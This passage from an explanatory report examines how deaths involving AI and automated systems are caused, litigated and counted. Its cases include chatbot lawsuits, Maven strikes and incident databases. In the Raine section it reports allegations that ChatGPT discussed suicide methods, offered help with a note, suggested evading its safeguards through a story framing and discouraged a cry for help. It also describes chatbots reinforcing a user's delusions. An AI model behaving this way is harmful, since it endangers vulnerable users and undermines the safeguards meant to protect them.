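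In India the dispute has been over the medical cause of death. Many states require poor households to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, a national identity number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, and to pass a fingerprint check when they collect subsidised grain. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand state, died in September 2017 after her family lost its ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she starved, while officials said she had malaria. The next month Ruplal Marandi, an elderly man in the same state, died after his family's fingerprints reportedly failed to match and they went without rations. His family also blamed hunger, and officials blamed illness.

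Both explanations could be true, because hunger weakens resistance to infection. A child with malaria might have survived if she had been eating properly, which would make the lost rations a but-for cause of a death from disease. Officials named only the illness, and so avoided the question of whether their own rules had contributed. Families and campaigners mostly blamed the Aadhaar requirement, but Jharkhand's food minister, Saryu Roy, blamed the state's chief secretary for ordering the cancellation of unlinked cards.

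### Counting deaths that nobody can identify

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many people a policy killed without knowing who they were. They compare people exposed to it with similar people who were not, and look for excess deaths. The relative risk, RR, is the risk of death in the exposed group divided by the risk in the other group. The share of deaths in the exposed group that are excess, called the attributable fraction, is

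(RR − 1)/RR.

Suppose an insurer denies care to 1,000 people, and this raises their risk of dying within a year from 10% to 12%. About 120 of them die within the year instead of about 100, so about 20 of the deaths are excess. The relative risk is 12/10, or 1.2, and the attributable fraction is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If nothing else distinguishes the 120 deaths, each has about a 17% chance of being due to the denial.

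| Risk of death after a denial (10% without it) | Deaths per 1,000 | Excess deaths | Chance that any one death was due to the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 15% | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 25% | 250 | 150 | 60% |

A civil court normally requires a cause to be more likely than not. With an attributable fraction of 17%, none of the 120 families could meet that standard with these statistics alone. Unless a law presumed causation, the insurer would owe nothing, even though it had caused about 20 deaths. If the risk of death rose to 25%, all 250 families could meet the standard, and the insurer might have to pay for 100 deaths it had not caused. A court could avoid both results by awarding each family the attributable fraction of full compensation, but the ordinary rule is all or nothing.

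Reading 17% as the chance that the denial caused each death also depends on several assumptions, including that the two groups are alike apart from the denial. Insurers probably deny care more often to patients who seem to be recovering, so a simple comparison with approved patients could hide harm.

The calculation also assumes that denials never save anyone. Some patients might avoid a fatal infection by leaving a nursing home early. If denials killed 30 people and saved 10, the excess would still be 20, but 30 of the 120 deaths, or 25%, would be due to a denial.

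The excess also leaves out a death that a denial brings forward from November to March of the same year, because the year's total doesn't change. The law generally treats hastening a death as causing it, so the true chance may be higher than 17%.

Evidence about a particular patient can change the figure too. The chance would be much higher than 17% for a patient who died of a fall three days after going home, with nobody there to help. It would be lower for someone like Lokken, who stayed in care for another year.

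Finally, chance affects small studies. If researchers observed 120 deaths among 1,000 people denied care and 100 among 1,000 similar people who received it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 fewer deaths to 47 more in the group denied care. They would need much larger groups to be confident that the denials had caused any deaths.

### Suicides after disability reassessments in England

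A study of disability benefits in England covered enough people for this kind of comparison. Between 2010 and 2013 the government reassessed 1.03 million people already receiving the main out-of-work disability benefit. It used a checklist called the Work Capability Assessment, which independent reviewers criticised as impersonal and mechanistic. People carried out the assessments, so the study is evidence about a standardised test, not AI.

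The reassessments went ahead at different rates across the country, partly because of staffing and technical problems. *'First, do no harm'* (Barr, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2015) used this variation to compare trends in 149 local authority areas, adjusting for deprivation, unemployment, wages and earlier trends in suicide. Each additional 10,000 reassessments were associated with about 6 additional suicides. Across the whole country, this came to 590 additional suicides (95% confidence interval 220 to 950), or about 5% of all suicides.

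The researchers also looked for effects where there should have been none. They found no significant link between reassessments and suicides among people over 65, who were too old to be reassessed, or between reassessments and heart conditions. Suicides increased after reassessments, not before. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't rule out some other local change that affected only people of working age. The Independent reported that the Department for Work and Pensions challenged the findings, while an outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the associations seemed valid.

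The main limitation is that the data describe areas rather than individuals, so Barr and colleagues could not tell whether the people who killed themselves were the ones the government had reassessed. A coroner can examine that question for one person. A few weeks before the study appeared, a coroner's report blamed a disabled man's suicide on the assessment.

Suppose, though, that all 590 extra suicides were among reassessed people. Whether any one family could meet the civil standard would depend on how many reassessed people would have killed themselves anyway. The study's figures imply a suicide risk of roughly 3.5 per 10,000 for the whole working-age population over the period, and reassessment added about 5.7 per 10,000. If disability claimants' usual risk was the same as everyone else's, reassessment would account for 5.7/9.2, or 62%, of the suicides among reassessed people, enough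 to meet the standard. But a very high proportion of claimants already had mental health problems. If their usual risk was three times the average, the share would fall to about 35%, and no family could win on the statistics alone, even though the number of extra suicides would be the same.

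## Who is responsible when a person's own act comes between the AI and the death?

A family that could prove a link between a computer system and a suicide would still face a legal obstacle, because the person who died carried out the final act. A person's act also comes between the system and the death when a chatbot user commits murder, or when an officer approves an air strike on a target that software proposed. But many of the people in these cases did not make the free, deliberate and informed choice that Hart and Honoré described. One was 14, another had delusions, and the officers behind a strike in Iran apparently believed they were bombing a military base.

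### Suicide as an intervening act

American and English courts traditionally held that a suicide ended everyone else's liability for the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a man injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court ruled that the railroad was not liable for his death because his own act was the proximate cause.

Courts have since made exceptions. A defendant may be liable if the original injury left the victim unable to understand or control what he was doing. In California, a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress may also be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Jails and psychiatric hospitals may be liable because part of their job is to keep people from harming themselves. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning to a prisoner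 who killed himself in a police cell. It ruled that his suicide could not break the chain of causation because it was the very act the police had a duty to guard against. But it halved the damages to reflect his share of the responsibility.

Most people who talk to a suicidal person have no such duty. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a 24-year-old man were not liable for his suicide, because they were not therapists and he was not in their custody. A chatbot company can argue that its product is more like a pastor than a hospital. Bereaved families can reply that the pastors weren't selling anything, and that a company creates the risk itself when it designs a product to act as a confidant.

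### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. He became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. On 28 February 2024 he asked what it would think if he came home right away. It encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to accept that argument at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim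 that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

This ruling, like the early one in the UnitedHealth case, made no finding about what caused the death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. At that point no jury had decided whether a chatbot had caused a suicide.

A jury would have had to interpret that last exchange. Setzer may have used "coming home" to mean dying, but nothing in the chatbot's reply indicates that the software detected this meaning. When he mentioned suicide openly in an earlier conversation, the chatbot told him not to do it. Garcia's stronger argument was that, over the preceding months, the app had drawn a child into a sexualised relationship and away from his ordinary life.

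### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, offered to help him write a note, and suggested he could get around its safeguards by saying his questions were for a story. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened and the conversations continued.

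The complaint also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. One exchange matters more, in which Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where somebody would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT advised him not to. If he would otherwise have left the sign, and his parents would have seen it in time, that reply was a but-for cause of his death.

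In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that Raine's death was due at least in part to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had reported taking more of a medication known to increase the risk of suicide, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

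The misuse defence is the weaker one. Under product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring the terms of service is predictable. The 100 warnings may help OpenAI show that its safeguards worked some of the time, but they also show that the software had detected the danger.

OpenAI may be making two arguments when it points to Raine's prior illness. One is that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, which denies but-for causation. His long history of suicidal thoughts is relevant evidence for this, but it isn't enough alone, because most people with suicidal thoughts don't kill themselves. The other argument is only that he was more vulnerable than most users. This is a much weaker defence, because a victim's frailty doesn't normally excuse the defendant.

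### When the user kills someone else

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had a history of mental illness and had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him through a printer. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December, in the first lawsuit to blame a chatbot company for a homicide.

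Soelberg's crime was deliberate, so OpenAI can argue that it broke the chain of causation. But the estate can argue that his choice was not informed, because he was acting on false beliefs that ChatGPT had reinforced. OpenAI can reply that he held those beliefs before he discussed them with ChatGPT. The complete conversations might show which beliefs he brought to ChatGPT and which first appeared in its replies. The estate said OpenAI had refused to hand them over, which puts the estate in much the same position as families who need crash data from Tesla.

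In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff considered telling the police but decided there was no sign of an imminent attack. Families of victims sued OpenAI. The closest legal precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 ruling in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. If the same duty applied to OpenAI, the shooter's act would be what the company had to guard against. The families would still have to show that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the shooter, and had once removed guns from the home and later returned them.

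### What a chat log can prove

A chat log records what the user and the chatbot wrote and when, but it can't show what the user would have done without the conversation. People who are already suicidal are also more likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot.

Some suicides will follow conversations with a chatbot by coincidence. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Courts also see only the logs of people who died. If a conversation persuaded someone to stay alive, there will be no lawsuit and probably no publicity.

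A criminal case about two teenagers shows what better evidence of causation looks like. In 2014 Michelle Carter sent her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, dozens of text messages urging him to kill himself. During the attempt he got out of his truck, and she told him over the phone to get back in. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 based on the phone call. He did not rely on the earlier messages because, in his view, Roy had broken the chain of causation by leaving the truck. Roy had changed his mind when Carter told him to get back in, so there was good reason to think he would have lived without the call.

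Lawyers in chatbot cases need to find a similar turning point. The exchange in which Raine was allegedly told not to leave a sign comes close. Medical records, web searches, messages to friends and evidence of earlier attempts could help show whether a person was becoming more or less likely to attempt suicide before the conversation. Engineers could also replay the user's messages to a version of the chatbot with stricter safeguards. That would show how that version would have replied, but not how the user would have reacted.

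To learn whether chatbots raise the suicide rate overall, researchers would have to look for excess deaths. They could, for example, compare similar groups of users before and after a company changed its model. As with denials of care, even a clear result would not show which deaths the chatbots had caused.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other possible targets in drone video and satellite images. It also includes the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes.

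One strike involving Maven has a fairly clear causal history. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the attack killed two farm labourers on their way home from work and blew off the arm of a third, known as Barakat. The commander's decision was a but-for cause of both deaths, and so was Maven's detection if nobody else would have spotted the vehicle in time. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Until then, nobody outside the military could have counted these as deaths involving AI.

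Shabibi wrote the article for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
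| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 added deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike. Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to the first 35 even if it never misidentified anybody.

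But the rules had also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without software, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from Maven's.

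The looser rules were already in force for about the last nine months of the "before" period. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would partly solve this problem, because the rules would be roughly constant. But nine months is a short baseline, and a few very deadly strikes could distort it.

Comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules, would be much better. Outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is classified, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

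The military made an exception after a series of strikes in Iraq in February 2024, when an official said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Even so, it is unclear from the admission whether Maven found the target near him, or whether analysts would have chosen it anyway.

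Secrecy also makes it impossible to confirm the military's more favourable view of Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or improved accuracy in Somalia. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with under 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. But the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so they may have been more accurate there.

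### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168.

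Trump initially suggested that Iran was responsible. Other people soon blamed AI, particularly Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military was using with Maven. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators were considering whether AI was at fault. The newspaper added that Claude does not directly create targets.

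Within a week, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who instead attributed the deaths to human analysts. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

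Neither explanation fits the account that Bloomberg published in September from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. The summary also says that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. So the original error was a human one in the records, and Maven repeated it.

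Other people had chances to correct the error. One analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration. The newsletter also cites Bloomberg's finding that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

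Maven was probably not a but-for cause of the original mistake. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had long been on a target list that people maintained, so the military might well have bombed it without any AI. There is a stronger case that someone would have caught the mistake without Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes. With a slower process, someone might have looked at a recent photograph, or the school might not have been on the first day's list. But officials had ordered an extensive assault, and they might have rushed the checks with older tools too.

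Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". This resembles Tesla's argument that its emergency brake was never designed to react to crossing traffic. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The change shows that the check was possible, although American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that a product was defective. Central Command also responded by using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

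The UN mission assessed the state's responsibility and didn't need to divide it between people and software. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported the mission's conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. Officers who honestly mistook the school for a base would have a defence against a charge of deliberately attacking civilians. But the laws of war also require attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, and someone who ignored warnings about a bad database has a weak excuse for relying on it. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

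The Pentagon has been slower to give its own answer. Its report was nearly complete for months, and in October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. That month David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody seriously disputes that, but it is still unclear how much the person who approved the strike knew about the target.

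### Blaming the software

Some writers worry that blaming AI lets commanders and governments escape responsibility. Baker (2026) argued in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting, and that the bombing resulted from choices people made over many years. In September, the libertarian magazine *Reason* made the broader argument that AI is a tool that lets governments do what they had long wanted to.

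The Minab case gives this worry some support. Officials cut the civilian-harm staff, set the pace of the assault and reportedly ignored the warnings. Blaming AI in headlines draws attention away from those decisions, and software can't resign or stand trial. But blaming humans was also convenient for some people. In March it appeared to clear Maven entirely, six months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Meanwhile, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials had told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. If Maven is credited with the campaign's speed, its effect on the quality of the checks should be examined just as closely.

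Devitt (2022) argues that after an incident, society will mostly blame the operators who work directly with the software and want to punish them, while those who create, deploy and maintain the system face little accountability. She calls such operators "cooked apples" rather than bad apples, because the military has put them where they can't exercise proper judgment. They may end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

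How much judgment an operator exercises can depend partly on how much time they spend. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers using Lavender, a system that marked suspected militants in Gaza, sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, despite knowing that around 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is accurate, the officers approved targets deliberately but could hardly have learned enough in 20 seconds to make an informed choice. The commanders who accepted that pace and error rate had more time to think, so they bear more of the blame.

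A person's approval can also exempt a system from the rules. In November 2026 governments were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target. A treaty based on that definition would not cover Maven, however little time an officer spent on each approval.

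## How are deaths from AI counted, and why do the counts disagree?

No official body publishes a total for deaths involving AI. Several unofficial lists exist, but they use different rules for what counts as AI, when AI has caused a death, and when two reports describe the same event. For one set of six cases, the choice of rule can change the total from 353 deaths to less than one.

### Why official statistics leave AI out

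According to the Milwaukee Independent, no government agency, international watchdog or industry group keeps a public database of deaths attributable to AI. That is a broad claim for a local news outlet, but it fits how governments collect statistics. Regulators gather reports about particular products, such as cars with driver assistance. Deaths involving chatbots, benefit decisions and air strikes fall to other agencies or to none, and no one is responsible for compiling a total.

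National mortality statistics can't show how many deaths involved AI. In the United States, a program described in the CDC's *MedCoder* turns the words on each death certificate into codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which cover diseases, injuries and the circumstances of injuries. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe would be coded as a pedestrian hit by a car, and a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would be coded by the method used. There is no code for AI, so even if a certifier mentioned the software, the statistics would not include it.

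Health agencies add causes of death when they need to. COVID-19 joined the official American list of leading causes after it became a concern, according to the New Mexico Department of Health's *International Classification of Disease (ICD) Codes*. Doctors described the disease in different ways, but the coding program gives "Coronavirus 2019", "SARS-CoV-2" and "Delta variant" the same code, U07.1 (Popular Science, *Machine learning is finally helping us track COVID deaths faster*).

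A code for AI would be harder to use than one for a virus, which a laboratory test can detect. To find out whether Autopilot was on, or what a chatbot wrote, a certifier would need data that the company usually holds. Even then, the code would record only that a system was present or active, so it would produce an involvement count, which covers all such deaths regardless of who was at fault.

### The unofficial lists

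Anyone can submit events to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project whose numbering had passed 1,600 by the summer of 2026. Its current rulebook, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". Editors have to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. This is a loose but-for test. The system doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, and an allegation in a lawsuit can be enough if the entry makes clear that it is an allegation.

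The AI Incident Database counts incidents, not deaths. A later lawsuit or official report about the same event is added to the existing entry, which prevents some double counting. But one entry can also cover several harmful events, as Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The lists of harmed parties don't reliably show how many people were harmed either. One entry about a ChatGPT user lists nine harmed parties, but only three are named people, and the other six are overlapping groups such as "Chatbot users". Counting deaths therefore requires reading the reports behind each entry.

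Hoffmann used the same database but applied a stricter test that required a "direct link" between the system's behaviour and the harm. Two careful researchers could therefore get different totals from the same entries.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of editors to identify AI incidents in the news. Its monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model discards news events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The models then classify the articles about each event, and the event takes the most common label. An event counts as an incident if an AI system "directly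 or indirectly leads to" harm, which is much broader than Hoffmann's test. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its description of the monitor gives two different averages for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

The software is designed to group articles about the same event, but it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Duplicates can appear even sooner, as three of the monitor's entries from August 2025 show. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), dated 27 August, covered a teenager's suicide. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), dated 29 August, covered the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in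 Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025), dated 30 August, covered the Connecticut deaths again, along with what was apparently the same teenager's suicide. The three entries add up to six deaths, although only three people had died, and the title of the third mentions only two deaths.

Automated summaries can also present allegations as facts. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), an entry from November 2025, includes a software-generated explanation that describes the AI's role as "a direct causal factor". No jury had decided whether the AI was a causal factor in any chatbot suicide case. One of the articles grouped under the entry was an opinion column.

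Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to rate the AI Incident Database's entries for 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the model is given only the reports in the database, so it can't correct a false allegation or find a missing death. The two projects are therefore not independent sources, and their agreement about a death doesn't make it better established. MIT also found that the most common purpose of the systems in the database was making deepfake videos, so a rise in incidents may have little to do with deaths.

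One developer has proposed an index of deaths, called DeathBench, on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects. It would cover "all deaths that are caused by AI", using a public, conservative method. "Caused" is a stricter standard than "implicated", and the developer admits that the original chat transcripts are missing in most cases. The developer also wants to give advocacy groups a running total to use against AI companies. This creates an incentive to include doubtful cases, though a public method would let critics remove them and recount.

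The Mercatus Center's *On Defining "Killer AI"*, by Nathan Summers and Sergio Coronado, instead defines a killer AI as one that, "either by design or by circumstance", directly leads to physical harm or death. The phrase "by circumstance" covers self-driving cars, which are not designed to kill, while "directly" narrows the definition. The OECD's wording could include a patient who died after an insurer's software contributed to a denial of care, but Summers and Coronado's would probably exclude that death because an employee made the decision. It is less clear whether their definition covers deaths involving chatbots. They want it to cover systems without a physical body, but they accept that it is difficult to say how such a system can directly lead to a death.

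### What one survey found

The closest thing to a published study of the deaths themselves is Tuovinen's *Death by AI*. In spring 2025 Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, for fatal or nearly fatal incidents. AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so it admits systems that a narrower list would reject. Tuovinen alone sorted the results into five categories:

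- robots, including vehicles and weapons
- essential services, such as policing, welfare and health care
- hazardous guidance, such as bad navigation directions
- algorithmic recommendations, mostly on social media
- conversational agents

Robots were by far the largest category, with over 50 incidents, but many of the machines were not under AI control. Industrial robots usually follow traditional programming, and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 incidents were fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, the vast majority of them Teslas, and in many of these it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 incidents were military. Some of these involved remotely controlled machines with no AI, and in almost all of the military incidents a person decided to attack.

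Tuovinen presents the survey as tentative and says several coders would probably produce more robust categories. The survey also went out of date quickly. It found two suicides that people had linked to chatbots. A later review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 36 separate cases of psychiatric harm, not all of them fatal, in 71 news articles. Counting articles instead of cases would have roughly doubled the review's total.

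Counts of older deaths also depend on whether robots are included. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier on Security, 2023) reports that workplace robots were responsible for 41 recorded deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017, and says this is likely an underestimate. All of these deaths would belong in a count of deaths from automation, but most would be left out if the count covered only machine-learning systems. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a worker killed by a factory robot in India in 2015, so its editors have not always limited it to systems that learn.

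### Six cases under four rules

The effect of the counting rules is easiest to see when each rule is applied to the same cases. Five were discussed earlier: the Tempe crash, the two BlueCruise crashes (counted as one case), the Key Largo crash, the Katy crash and the two 737 MAX crashes (also counted as one case). The sixth is a 2026 crash in Dallas, Texas, in which one person died and which involved a Waymo, a taxi with no human driver. These six are examples, not an estimate of all deaths, because they leave out Joshua Brown, Walter Huang and many others.

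| Case | Any automated system | But-for cause | Official finding against system or maker | Share set by a jury or admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 1 | 1 | 1 | None set |
| BlueCruise | 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 | None set |
| Key Largo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Katy | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 so far | None set |
| Dallas | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 assumed | None set |
| 737 MAX | 346 | 346 | 346 | 157 (Ethiopian crash only) |
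| **Total** | **353** | **349 to 353** | **351** | **157.33** |
| **Total without MCAS** | **7** | **3 to 7** | **5** | **0.33** |

The biggest difference comes from the definition of AI. Excluding MCAS, which followed fixed rules, cuts the first total from 353 to 7. Including the Uber death in those 7 is also a judgement, because the car's one-second braking delay was a fixed rule inside a system that also used learned components. The total falls to 6 if pressing the accelerator in the Katy crash meant that Autopilot was no longer driving.

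The but-for column depends on what would have happened without the system. Uber sent its car out only to test the software, so without the software there would have been no trip. In San Antonio, the NTSB traced the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, so the driver would probably have paid more attention without it. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and might have killed the same two people in an ordinary car. For Key Largo, the table follows the jury, which found that a defect helped cause the harm, though Tesla's appeal could change that finding. The Katy driver might have floored the accelerator in any car. The Dallas figure is a range because knowing only that a system was involved reveals little about cause. A strict but-for rule would also add the diver who died recovering bodies after the Lion Air crash.

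The third rule still depends on judgment, though it looks more objective, because someone has to decide which findings qualify. The table includes findings of contributing factors, such as Uber's poor safety culture and the limits of Ford's system. If a finding had to name the system or its maker as the main cause, the total without MCAS would be zero. The NTSB put the human driver first among the causes in Tempe and in both BlueCruise crashes, and the Key Largo jury gave George McGee 67% of the fault. The rule also undercounts recent cases, because investigations take time. The table assumes no finding against Waymo.

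Most deaths are never assigned a fraction of fault, although fractions seem fairer than all-or-nothing counting. Uber settled, and so did most of the Lion Air families. The figure of 157 for the Ethiopian crash comes from Boeing's admission of full responsibility. Applying the Key Largo jury's 33% to all seven road deaths would give a total of 2.31, but there is no reason to think another jury would have divided the fault the same way in Tempe or Dallas. The 33% is also a share of fault, not the probability that a safer design would have saved Naibel Benavides Leon.

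### Which deaths get onto a list

Most lists start from the news, and journalists don't cover all deaths equally. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. Hoffmann counted 279 incidents added to the database between January and October 2025. Atherton told Booth (2026), for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise partly reflected greater media scrutiny, and that the reports still covered only a fraction of the harm people experience. The count also depends on how hard editors search. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributed one group of local cases in its May to July 2026 roundup partly to a deliberate search.

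Lawsuits also affect which deaths are counted, because a complaint supplies names, dates and quotations from conversations that would otherwise stay private. A death is therefore more likely to enter the record if the victim has relatives who can sue and there is a company worth suing. The two Syrian labourers killed in the 2019 Maven strike had neither. Lawsuits can also make a count too high, because a complaint presents one side's account and, if the case settles, a court may never test it.

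Slow and scattered deaths are the least likely to appear in the database. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a study that finds a statistical pattern without identifying individual events is normally an "issue", not an incident. If software had carried out the disability reassessments that Barr and colleagues studied in England, their estimate of 590 additional suicides would still add no incidents unless somebody documented particular cases. This rule is sensible for an archive of events, but it means that a well-supported estimate of hundreds of deaths can add less to the count than one disputed lawsuit.

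None of the lists subtracts the deaths that AI prevents. Under the guide, a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't count even as a near harm, and a car that brakes in time for a pedestrian isn't listed. This is reasonable for a record of failures, and a hospital reviewing deaths in surgery doesn't subtract the patients it saved either. But a longer list can't show that a technology is making people less safe overall, because that requires comparing rates.

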